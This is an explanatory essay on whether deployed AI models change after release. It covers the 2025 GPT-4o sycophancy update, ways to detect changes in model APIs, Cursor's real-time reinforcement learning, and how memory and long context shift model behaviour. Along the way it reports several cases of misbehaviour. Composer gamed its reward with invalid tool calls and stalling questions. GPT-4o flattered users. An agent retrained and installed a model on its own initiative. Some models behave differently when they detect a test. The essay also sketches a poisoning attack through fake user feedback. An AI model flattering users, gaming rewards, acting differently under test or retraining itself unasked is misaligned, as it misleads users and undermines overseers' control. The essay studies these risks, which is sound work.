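OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its reinforcement learning. It believes this and other changes, including some to how it used memory and newer data, together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check.

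As a hypothetical example, suppose a user describes a reckless plan to quit a job. A candid answer gets 0.9 on the main score and 0.3 on the ratings score, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.54. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training adjusts the model toward flattery even though nobody chose flattery as a goal.

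The update's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, and no test before release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call". It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

In this case, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, tested it and released it, and the tests missed a fault, so the case doesn't show a model learning while people use it. But the new version kept the same name. A researcher who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Wednesday and again on Saturday would have tested two different models.

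### The slow route from conversations to weights

When a user rates an answer, the weights of the model that gave it do not change. The company collects the ratings and, where its privacy terms and the user's settings allow, the conversations. It uses them to train a candidate for a later version, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes and as CodeBot's developer did for CodeBot 2. The company tests the candidate before deciding whether to release it.

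OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a score during training, and it used them again in a trial with a small group of users when deciding whether to release the resulting model. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, both steps favor the same fault, so the trial is a weak check on the training.

Online learning differs from this route partly in speed, since Cursor completes its cycle several times a day. The slower route gives people time to review a candidate model and reject it. OpenAI's staff could have rejected one in April 2025, after their own testers gave a warning, but they released it.

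### Testing for changes from outside

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's weights, but they can send it the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers change. However, answers vary even if the weights stay the same, because developers add randomness to the choice of words. The underlying probabilities also fluctuate, because the hardware processes each request together with other people's.

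Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the fact that some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest next words. Every hour they sent each model the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of those probabilities. They then compared each set of 24 responses with the following 24:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|$$

Here *n* is the number of different words observed, and *ā* and *b̄* are a word's average log probabilities in the two sets. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A difference of 1 in log probability means a word has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, checking one model every hour would cost 14 cents a year.

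Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one company, for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was at OpenAI, where they monitored 19 endpoints, and one was at xAI. Another 34 were in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and many companies host.

This is moderately good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. The observations of its endpoints add up to 6.9 years. If changes occur independently, finding none is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. The high threshold would also miss small changes, and comparing one day with the next could miss gradual drift. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers. The method cannot monitor GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI does not provide log probabilities for that model.

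Other methods need only the text of the answers. With randomness turned off, a model picks the most probable next word, so a small change in the weights usually leaves the text unchanged. But if two words are almost exactly tied, even a tiny change can affect which one the model picks. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) easily found prompts that produce such ties for most of the endpoints they tested. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

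In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 800 short requests every few hours and compared the overall distribution of the replies. In their first test, on a model they hosted themselves, the method detected a switch to another model, a newer version or a compressed copy at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a slight change in randomness.

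They then monitored the open model Kimi K2. In November 2025, the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was stable throughout, while nearly every check at another host, DeepInfra, found a change. The cause was more likely the way DeepInfra ran the model, since the company was presumably not retraining it every few hours. In December, the method detected a change at a third host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

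### Changes without retraining

The DeepInfra and Parasail cases show that a detected change does not necessarily mean the weights changed. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. They asked some of the companies about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to share details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

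Changing a model's instructions can alter its behavior as noticeably as retraining it. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which Grok users on X got a version with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The model's weights need not have changed in any of them.

Faults in the software and hardware that run a model can also make its answers worse. In 2025 such faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, and Anthropic took weeks to detect them. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an error that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. It kept the models' names and advised affected customers to rerun their tests. Earlier that year, OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and said the weights were unchanged.

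Compression is harder to classify because rounding the weights to save memory changes them, and can change the model's answers, without the model learning anything. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision of each model. If the frozen-weights property is about learning, compression after release would preserve it, but the same-model property would fail because users would no longer have the file that the testers examined.

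These differences affect how a company can fix a problem. It can correct the model's instructions in minutes, as OpenAI did that Sunday night, and it can reload an uncompressed copy of the model. If training caused the problem, the company has to go back to an older checkpoint or train the model further.

### Fixed versions with short lives

A developer that promises never to change a model version can still release the next one soon after. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the release of GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The *Release Notes* from SpaceXSI, which other documentation calls xAI, date Grok 4.5 to July 8, Grok 4.6 to August 12 and Grok 4.7 to September 21.

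GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol, a shorter time than the four weeks of testing that CodeBot received. An outside institute that began testing GPT-6 Sol on its release date would have had one week before a newer version appeared. OpenAI itself may have had longer to test GPT-6.1 Sol, since a company can develop and test several versions at once.

The older version usually remains available for a while. OpenAI usually promises six months' notice before retiring a model, but only three for specialized variants such as its chat models. Preview versions can disappear sooner. Google shut down a preview of its Antigravity agent on October 5, though the preview's name dated it to May 2026. Test reports on an old version stay accurate, but they apply to fewer people as customers move to its successor.

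None of the four developers' version policies or release notes describes serving successive checkpoints of a single never-ending RL run under one name. Frequent releases may suggest that a developer is serving such checkpoints, much as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's policy rules out doing so under a pinned name. OpenAI lists when it updated `chat-latest`, but not how the successive models are related.

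OpenAI's account of GPT-4o suggests that, at least in 2025, its updates came from separate training runs with a shared starting point. OpenAI wrote that each update involved new post-training and that post-training starts from a pretrained base model. Even if a developer did serve checkpoints from an unfinished run, each one could stay frozen while people used it, and the practical question would be whether anyone had time to test it.

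### Open weights

Open-weight models are the most reliably fixed in one respect, because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. People can compare hashes to confirm that two copies are identical. But anyone with a copy can retrain it, so an open model's name does not reliably indicate which weights a particular company is running.

Someone can retrain a model without intending to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes experiments in which one copy of an open-weight model powered an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language, and another copy powered a coding agent responsible for maintaining that application. At first the application got none of its test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix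 this, without mentioning training.

The agent identified the shared model as the source of the problem, retrained it, and installed the new version, which from then on powered both the application and future copies of the agent. The researchers also showed that such retraining can have lasting side effects. A retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source, and in another case retraining removed a refusal the model had learned.

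The researchers had given the agent the weights, the training tools and the ability to install a new model. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models sometimes proposed retraining when nothing in the task suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The result therefore shows that a company can authorize an agent to do maintenance and end up with a model that nobody decided to train, but not how often this happens in ordinary companies. The developer's original file would be intact, and any test report on it would still be accurate, but the company's users would be using a different model.

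## Learning continuously from live users

In Irregular's experiments, users' complaints changed a model's weights without anyone planning it. Cursor built a system to do this deliberately, and has used it on two models. Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Composer is an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code on request. They are the best-documented case of online learning in widely used language models.

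### How Cursor updates a model in use

Cursor started with Tab and then extended the method to Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users.
2. Software in the editor records how people respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these interactions.
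3. Cursor turns the responses into rewards.
4. A training program uses the rewards to adjust all of Composer's weights, which produces a new checkpoint.
5. Cursor tests the new checkpoint, partly on CursorBench, its own set of programming tasks.
6. If the tests show no significant decline, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

Between updates, a checkpoint's weights don't change, as with any other model. Unlike in the slower route, each checkpoint is trained on responses to the one just before it, and testing has to fit into the same five hours as everything else. Cursor described these updates only for Auto, a setting in which it chooses the model for the user. Programmers who selected a version of Composer by name may have had one that was not being updated.

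In a simplified version of Tab's reward from Jackson and colleagues' earlier post, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore earns the most by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

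The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Tab seems to have learned mainly to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 30. The number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49.

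Cursor compared versions of Composer by giving them to different groups of users. With the updated version of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or a margin of error. The shorter delay may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

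Cursor trains Composer on live user data rather than only in simulation, where mistakes wouldn't affect users. Its engineers' reason is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real sessions also avoids differences between simulated and real computers that can change the model's behavior. Federico Cassano, who worked on Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then behaves differently than it does in production.

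### Why the data should come from the current model

Cursor replaces checkpoints quickly partly because of the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Tab's training uses a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does, *R* is the reward for doing it, and *π* is the probability that a model with weights *θ* does it. The formula gives the change in the weights that raises the average reward fastest. To estimate this change, the training program samples many of the model's suggestions and makes each one more or less likely in proportion to its reward. But the estimate is correct only if the suggestions came from the model with the current weights.

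For example, suppose a model can offer suggestion A or suggestion B. Users accept A 50% of the time and B 65% of the time, so under Tab's simplified reward A earns 0.25 on average and B earns 0.40. The previous checkpoint offered B 20% of the time, and the current one offers it 60% of the time. In the simplest formulation, each record of a suggestion pushes the model toward that suggestion by its reward multiplied by the current probability of choosing the other one. The average push per record is 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 for B and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for A.

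| 100 records from | Records of A | Total push toward A | Records of B | Total push toward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the current checkpoint | 40 | 6.0 | 60 | 9.6 |
| the previous checkpoint | 80 | 12.0 | 20 | 3.2 |

Training on fresh records correctly favors B, but training on old ones favors A because the old model offered A so often. A training program can correct for this by giving more weight to records that the old model was less likely to produce than the new one. However, the corrected estimate gets noisier as the two models differ more.

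Cursor keeps Tab's training data fresh by taking only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. At that speed it could complete 12 to 16 rounds a day. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so each round would cover roughly 25 to 33 million. Composer's cycle takes five hours, which is short enough that all or almost all of its training data comes from the current checkpoint.

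Learning from live users will be harder with agents that work alone for longer. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks at the result. If a user judges an agent's overnight work ten hours later, a five-hour cycle would already have replaced the checkpoint twice. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user is judging a complete result. They are adapting the cycle to it. Cursor's current method is least suited to the agents that do the longest tasks, which are also the ones that matter most to the dispute about the frontier.

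### Two faults in Composer's rewards

Reward hacking is behavior that raises a model's score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Cursor found two examples in Composer while the model was learning from live users.

The first involved tool calls, the requests a model makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the example would then not count against it. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

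The second fault involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question instead. This is hard to spot in any single conversation, because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. Nothing in the reward ever made asking less attractive than editing, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

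Jackson and colleagues argue that live learning makes reward hacking more likely but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, cheating just produces a higher score. Real users want working code, so they object, and each hack becomes "a bug report". This works if users notice the problem and mind it. When OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, the fault was flattery, which many people like. Even with Composer's questions, monitoring revealed the fault, according to the post, and by then some programmers had already received questions instead of edits, which would not have happened in a simulation.

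### Whether this is frontier practice

Composer suggests that learning from live users is not limited to minor autocomplete models, because its performance came close to the frontier. In June 2026, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. It scored 63, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65. Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting.

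Composer probably got most of its ability from sources other than live users. Cursor built versions 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first gave the model more pretraining and then large-scale RL on realistic programming problems. Composer 2.5 was trained the same way with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and the RL took place in a simulated version of Cursor's harness. Jackson and colleagues themselves call simulated environments the primary way of training models like Composer.

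Cursor's published results for live learning also come from an older version, Composer 1.5. They show that a company can run the cycle on a capable agent without ruining it, and can improve it somewhat. The evidence for near-frontier performance is the third-place ranking, which belongs to a later version that Cursor credits to other methods in its published recipe.

Even Cursor does much of its learning from users slowly, through successive training runs. In a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson explains that people rate responses and leave comments. Cursor then sorts the weaknesses this feedback reveals and creates harder tasks for the next training run. The company also tests which of two checkpoints users prefer. Robinson calls the basic version of this process "pretty slow" because it allows only one big training run at a time.

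Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX, which also owns the developer of Grok, had completed its acquisition of the company. By early November, the model menu on Cursor's front page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed only Grok. Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) that the product became Grok Build on November 30 but kept Cursor's harness.

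Data from Cursor's users now help to train a general-purpose model. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens from Cursor that capture real interactions between developers and agents. But this learning from users took place in a training run before release. For the next version, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a longer training run, example solutions generated by Grok 4.5, and then RL on a wide range of tasks. Neither announcement mentions real-time RL, so it is unclear whether Cursor still updates any model every few hours.

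### Weekly updates and feedback at other companies

xAI has claimed to update Grok weekly. An update every week would be fast for a frontier developer, but it would not by itself amount to online learning. Cursor could complete more than 30 of Composer's cycles in a week, and a week is also long enough to train a candidate on practice tasks, test it and release it without using any live data. To count as online learning, the responses to one week's model would have to train the next week's. Otherwise these are ordinary version updates on a tight schedule.

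Elon Musk's description of a later model fits the conventional sequence. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), Musk said on November 10 that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered RL, with a limited release to follow. His description covers how xAI builds a major version and does not rule out smaller weekly updates after release.

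Other companies use feedback in superficially similar ways. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, writes that feedback from production "directly drives iterations on the training runs". In its example, the company realized that its agent lacked tools for efficiently tracing definitions and references through a program. It added such tools to both Windsurf and its training setup, then retrained the model. People diagnosed the problem and chose the remedy, so users influenced the weights only indirectly. Researchers at Meta described a more direct method in 2025. They trained one model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart, then used its predictions as part of the reward for training another.

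Public evidence still suggests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take the slower route. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's promise about pinned model names, but that promise does not cover the company's own apps.

### Turning conversations into training data

Most conversations do not end with a signal as clear as an accepted edit, so researchers are looking for ways to learn from what users write. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that a model can often correct its answer after seeing the user's complaint. They use the corrected behavior to train the original model.

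In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The model answers yes but then adds a few words of explanation, and the user objects. The method runs the same model on the original question again, this time with the objection attached. It does not need a new answer. It only needs to know how likely each word of the old answer would have been if the model had seen the objection first:

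$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the original probability of the *i*-th word or word fragment of the answer, and *q*ᵢ is its probability with the objection attached. If the probability of the first word of the explanation falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when the objection is attached, then *A* is about −2.3 and training makes that word less likely. The word "yes" stays about as probable, so training hardly affects it. Training on a single complaint can therefore correct one part of an answer with little effect on the rest.

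Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on 14,000 real conversations, which gave them about 50,000 pairs of an answer and a follow-up message. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters mostly improved slightly. Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its win rate against a reference model in a general comparison rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more in that comparison, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard math and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

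The models learned from old conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from live users. The complaints in that data were about other models' answers, which makes it an extreme case of stale data, so it is encouraging that the method still worked. A harder problem is that, under idealized assumptions, the method pushes the model toward whatever the user wants. If a user objects to a justified refusal, the method makes that refusal less likely.

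Microsoft's *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* avoids rewards in a different way. A model plays a simple text game, such as crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, without being told the rules, and writes notes on what it learns from 15 to 50 games. The researchers then train the model to respond without the notes the way a copy of it responds with them. Each round of this training uses 1,280 or 6,400 further games, and the improved model then plays again to write better notes.

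Success rates rose from round to round, and by the third round one model's responses were about 30% shorter. However, a game accurately signals that the player has fallen into a hole, while a customer may not know that anything has gone wrong or may be too polite to mention it.

### When learning from feedback decays

The longest test of that problem comes from Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, published in November. Most earlier studies measured one or a few rounds of learning. Kongsilp ran 127 simulations lasting up to a year, most of them with a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B, that shopped in an imitation online store. Each day it attempted 30 purchases, and a simulated user reacted to each one. A judge then decided which attempts were worth learning from, and overnight the model trained a small add-on to its weights on those attempts. Most mornings it took the same test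 of 50 purchases that it never practiced. The simulations differed mainly in the judge:

| Who judged the attempts | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| Nobody, so the model did not learn | 14 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| A fixed rule applied to the user's stated verdict | 42 |
| The store's true score | 63 |

All the models started at about 13. A model that judged itself averaged 55 after a week but then lost most of that gain. Kongsilp continued for a year with the version that also heard from the user, and it ended with an average score of 5, with three of the five simulations at 0. A simulation that used the true score ended the year at 61, so constant retraining itself did not cause the decline. The model declined because it learned from its own mistakes as if they were successes, and each night's errors affected the next day's work.

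Kongsilp then tried a separate judge, a frozen model that read only the user's request and reaction. The second version of this judge scored attempts to help more realistic users, some of whom were polite about failure. One shopper asked for size 6.5 loafers under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying, and the judge gave the attempt the top score. Three of five simulations collapsed after the first night, though the model had learned from only one to three such failures in each.

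A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified 1% of polite complaints and abandoned requests as successes, compared with about 16% for the second version. After two weeks, four of its five simulations scored 53 to 60, close to what the true score achieved. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 those four simulations' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though the lessons stayed accurate. Across 97 two-week simulations in the store, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81).

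Reading users' reactions more accurately cannot help when users don't know the outcome. Kongsilp also tested the third judge on a customer-service benchmark in which the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, so the customer can't check an agent's false claim to have changed a flight. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it chose as lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

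These results apply only partly to Cursor. The shopping model mostly learned one habit, completing a purchase, and a "collapsed" model was one that had stopped buying. It was also about 1,700 times smaller than Composer 2.5, and nobody checked an update before it took effect. Cursor's test of each checkpoint would probably have caught a collapse like those on the first night. The slow decline is more worrying, because the four simulations lost only about one point a day between day 14 and day 60. If a company compared each checkpoint only with the one before it, every update might pass. To catch the decline, it would also have to compare today's model with one from a month ago.

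Cursor mainly measures success by whether an edit stays in the code, which is harder to fake than a thank-you. But this measure has the same weakness as the customer-service test. If Composer writes a function with a security hole and the programmer doesn't notice, the edit stays and the training program counts it as a success.

### Forgetting, noise and poisoning

Catastrophic forgetting remains an obstacle even when all the training feedback is correct. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the model was trained on airline and retail cases but tested on phone support as well. Its overall score fell even when the true outcome was used as feedback. Real use is similarly uneven. If most of CodeBot's users write Python, updates that improve its Python could gradually worsen its Fortran, and few users would be affected and able to report it.

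Some training methods reduce the problem. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* trains a model on answers it generates itself, which preserved its ability to follow instructions better than training on answers from another source. But add-ons designed to protect earlier learning did not stop the shopping model from getting worse when it judged itself. With all four designs that Kongsilp tried, performance peaked in the first week and had declined by day 14, which makes sense if learning the wrong things, rather than forgetting, caused most of the damage.

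User feedback is noisy, so learning from it takes a lot of data, which limits the companies that can do it. A user may delete a good edit because the project changed, or send an angry message about something else. Jackson and colleagues write that they need large batches to see progress even when the data is fresh. As a rough example, suppose 10% of follow-up messages express dissatisfaction and an update lowers that share by 3.13%, to about 9.7%. A company would need around 140,000 messages for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Cursor can collect that many quickly, but a company whose product gets 1,000 messages a day would need most of a year.

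Some feedback is also hostile. The standard example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Users quickly got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay is an inexact precedent because users produced some of the worst posts by telling it to repeat their words, which required no learning. But it did show that some people will try to control what a system learns from its users.

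Cursor's design is less exposed than Tay's because it combines feedback from a very large number of sessions and tests each checkpoint before release. However, a careful attacker could target a narrow part of the model's behavior. Suppose CodeBot makes 10 million suggestions a day, of which 200 involve a little-known encryption library. An attacker with many accounts could request and accept 300 insecure suggestions for that library. These would add only 0.003% to the day's total but make up 60% of the feedback on the library, and a test of general programming skill would be unlikely to reveal the resulting change in the model. Cursor's two posts on online learning discuss faults that its models found in the rewards, but not users who might try to corrupt them.

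## Whether memory counts as learning

Cursor's method changes a model's weights. Far more people use products that store information about them without changing the weights, and whether this counts as learning depends on the definition of learning. In a January 2026 post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez argued that it doesn't, because ChatGPT is only looking up information when it recalls a user's name. In May, a paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Barez, counted stored memory as a form of continual learning. The answers differ because the post is about models, while the paper is about whole systems, including whatever they store.

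### A correction on Monday, a question on Friday

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning. A system can adapt within a session, through stored memory, or by changing its own parameters, such as weights. They compare these with a frozen system, which treats every question independently.

Suppose a programmer asks CodeBot on Monday how to read a file with the company's in-house library. CodeBot suggests a function that the library no longer has, a mistake it makes in 80% of attempts. The programmer corrects it, then asks the same question in a new conversation on Friday. The table gives hypothetical probabilities that CodeBot repeats the mistake. Each row includes the abilities in the rows above it, and in the last row the developer has used the correction to train the weights that all users share.

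| CodeBot | Monday, same conversation | Friday, same programmer | Friday, a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| is frozen | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| adapts within a session | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| adapts through stored memory | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| changes its parameters | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Only the frozen CodeBot passes the test, because its chance of giving each answer stays the same no matter who asks or when. Even the frozen version is right 20% of the time, so one correct answer on Friday would prove little, and a tester would have to ask repeatedly.

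The last column depends on whether users share the memory or the trained parameters. The colleague also benefits from the correction if the whole team uses one memory, but not if the developer trains a separate add-on for each user, even though that training changes parameters.

Now suppose that CodeBot never adapts, but on Wednesday the developer releases CodeBot 2, which knows the library. Friday's answer improves, but Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count a new release as continual learning, nor one-off fine-tuning by a customer. They are interested in systems that adapt automatically, and in both of these cases somebody decided to change the system.

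Of the four claims about the boundary, the frozen-weights claim fails only in the last row. The same-model claim is harder to judge in the row for stored memory. On Friday the programmer is still using the weights that the testers examined, but the system now includes a note about the library that it didn't have during testing. The containment and early-work claims concern what happens before release, so memory that builds up afterward doesn't affect them.

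### Memory in current products

ChatGPT has had memory since April 2024. At first it mainly saved facts when users told it to. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and selects what to remember. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company introduced a more capable version in June 2026 and began extending it to free accounts. This version also revises old memories without being asked, so after a trip "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* adds that memory can also draw on saved files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

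OpenAI writes that memory in ChatGPT has to work for "hundreds of millions of users". That is the scale the system has to handle, not a count of people who have memory switched on, but it is still far more users than any known system that learns from live users by changing its weights has served.

Personal agents rely on memory even more, because they work between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe "dots", agents launched on September 29 that each have their own computer in the cloud. A dot uses the same memory whether its owner writes to it in the app or by text message. OpenAI began with a gradual rollout to adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans and a test version for Enterprise customers.

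The coding agents Claude Code and OpenClaw also keep lasting memories of their users, and OpenClaw stores them as ordinary text files that the agent reads and edits. Some agents also have saved skills, which are written instructions that the agent loads for a particular type of task. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify these skills as storage too. If an agent writes down how it solved a problem and follows those notes a month later, it has adapted without any training.

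### Long conversations and user profiles

A long conversation can change a model's answers without any memory feature. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, gave models 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Reading had less effect, with 13.5% of GPT-5's positions on political questions shifting after it read long political texts. The debates covered questions on which models often disagree, and changing an answer after hearing a good argument is not obviously a fault, though it is more worrying when the question is whether to help with a harmful request.

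*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed simulated conversations for about 100 turns. The share of safe responses fell as the conversations went on, in one case to 15%. After 30 or 40 turns, about half or more of the simulated user's messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, but the share of safe responses did not recover. This suggests that earlier messages still affected the model's responses, though the study does not show that they were the only cause.

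Memory can carry such effects into new conversations. Training made GPT-4o flatter people, but a stored profile of the user can have a similar effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. They then compared personal advice from five models with and without this history. A memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

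In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user raised unjustified agreement, meaning agreement that the facts or the situation did not support, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

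In the experiment's controls, somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about math and science slightly reduced unjustified agreement. So the models were responding to information about the user, not just to extra text. The matching profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. Real memories are often messier than a neat paragraph placed just before a question, so the average effect in ordinary use could well be smaller.

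### Memories that build up during work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and summarize the strategies it had used, then asked it to write harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them, although its weights were the same. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so more than half of the requests it no longer refused still didn't produce working harmful code. The study compared summaries with no summaries, so either the strategies themselves or simply the extra text could have caused the change.

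It is harder to tell whether an agent becomes less safe as its memory grows. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant with memory on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the period before the company collapsed. The assistant's violations, such as revealing private information, increased over time. Violations by an assistant without memory also increased, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

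The researchers therefore kept the questions the same and changed only the memory. After every 200 interactions, they saved a copy of the memory and asked 40 harmless questions, each with and without it. They attributed a violation to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored.

They did this for eight memory designs in two simulated offices (a medical practice and a university registrar), as well as for Enron. In the simulated offices, designs that searched widely through old material eventually caused violations on roughly 30 to 50% of the questions. A design that favored recent material stayed mostly between 10 and 20%. The upward trend largely remained when the researchers shuffled past interactions, so the memory's contents mattered more than their order.

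These percentages are not estimates of how often memory causes harm in real offices, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused at least one design to fail. A random sample of harmless questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The measure also counts answers that memory made unsafe without subtracting those it made safer, although in a separate comparison the agents with memory committed more violations overall.

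The same study tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, on 20 software tasks in which the agent could expose passwords by following its own old notes. The researchers added as much as 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work history. Violations increased with the length of the history in all seven combinations of model and agent tested. With GPT-5.4, the violation rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, or two and six of the 20 tasks. No agent warned that its actions were unsafe.

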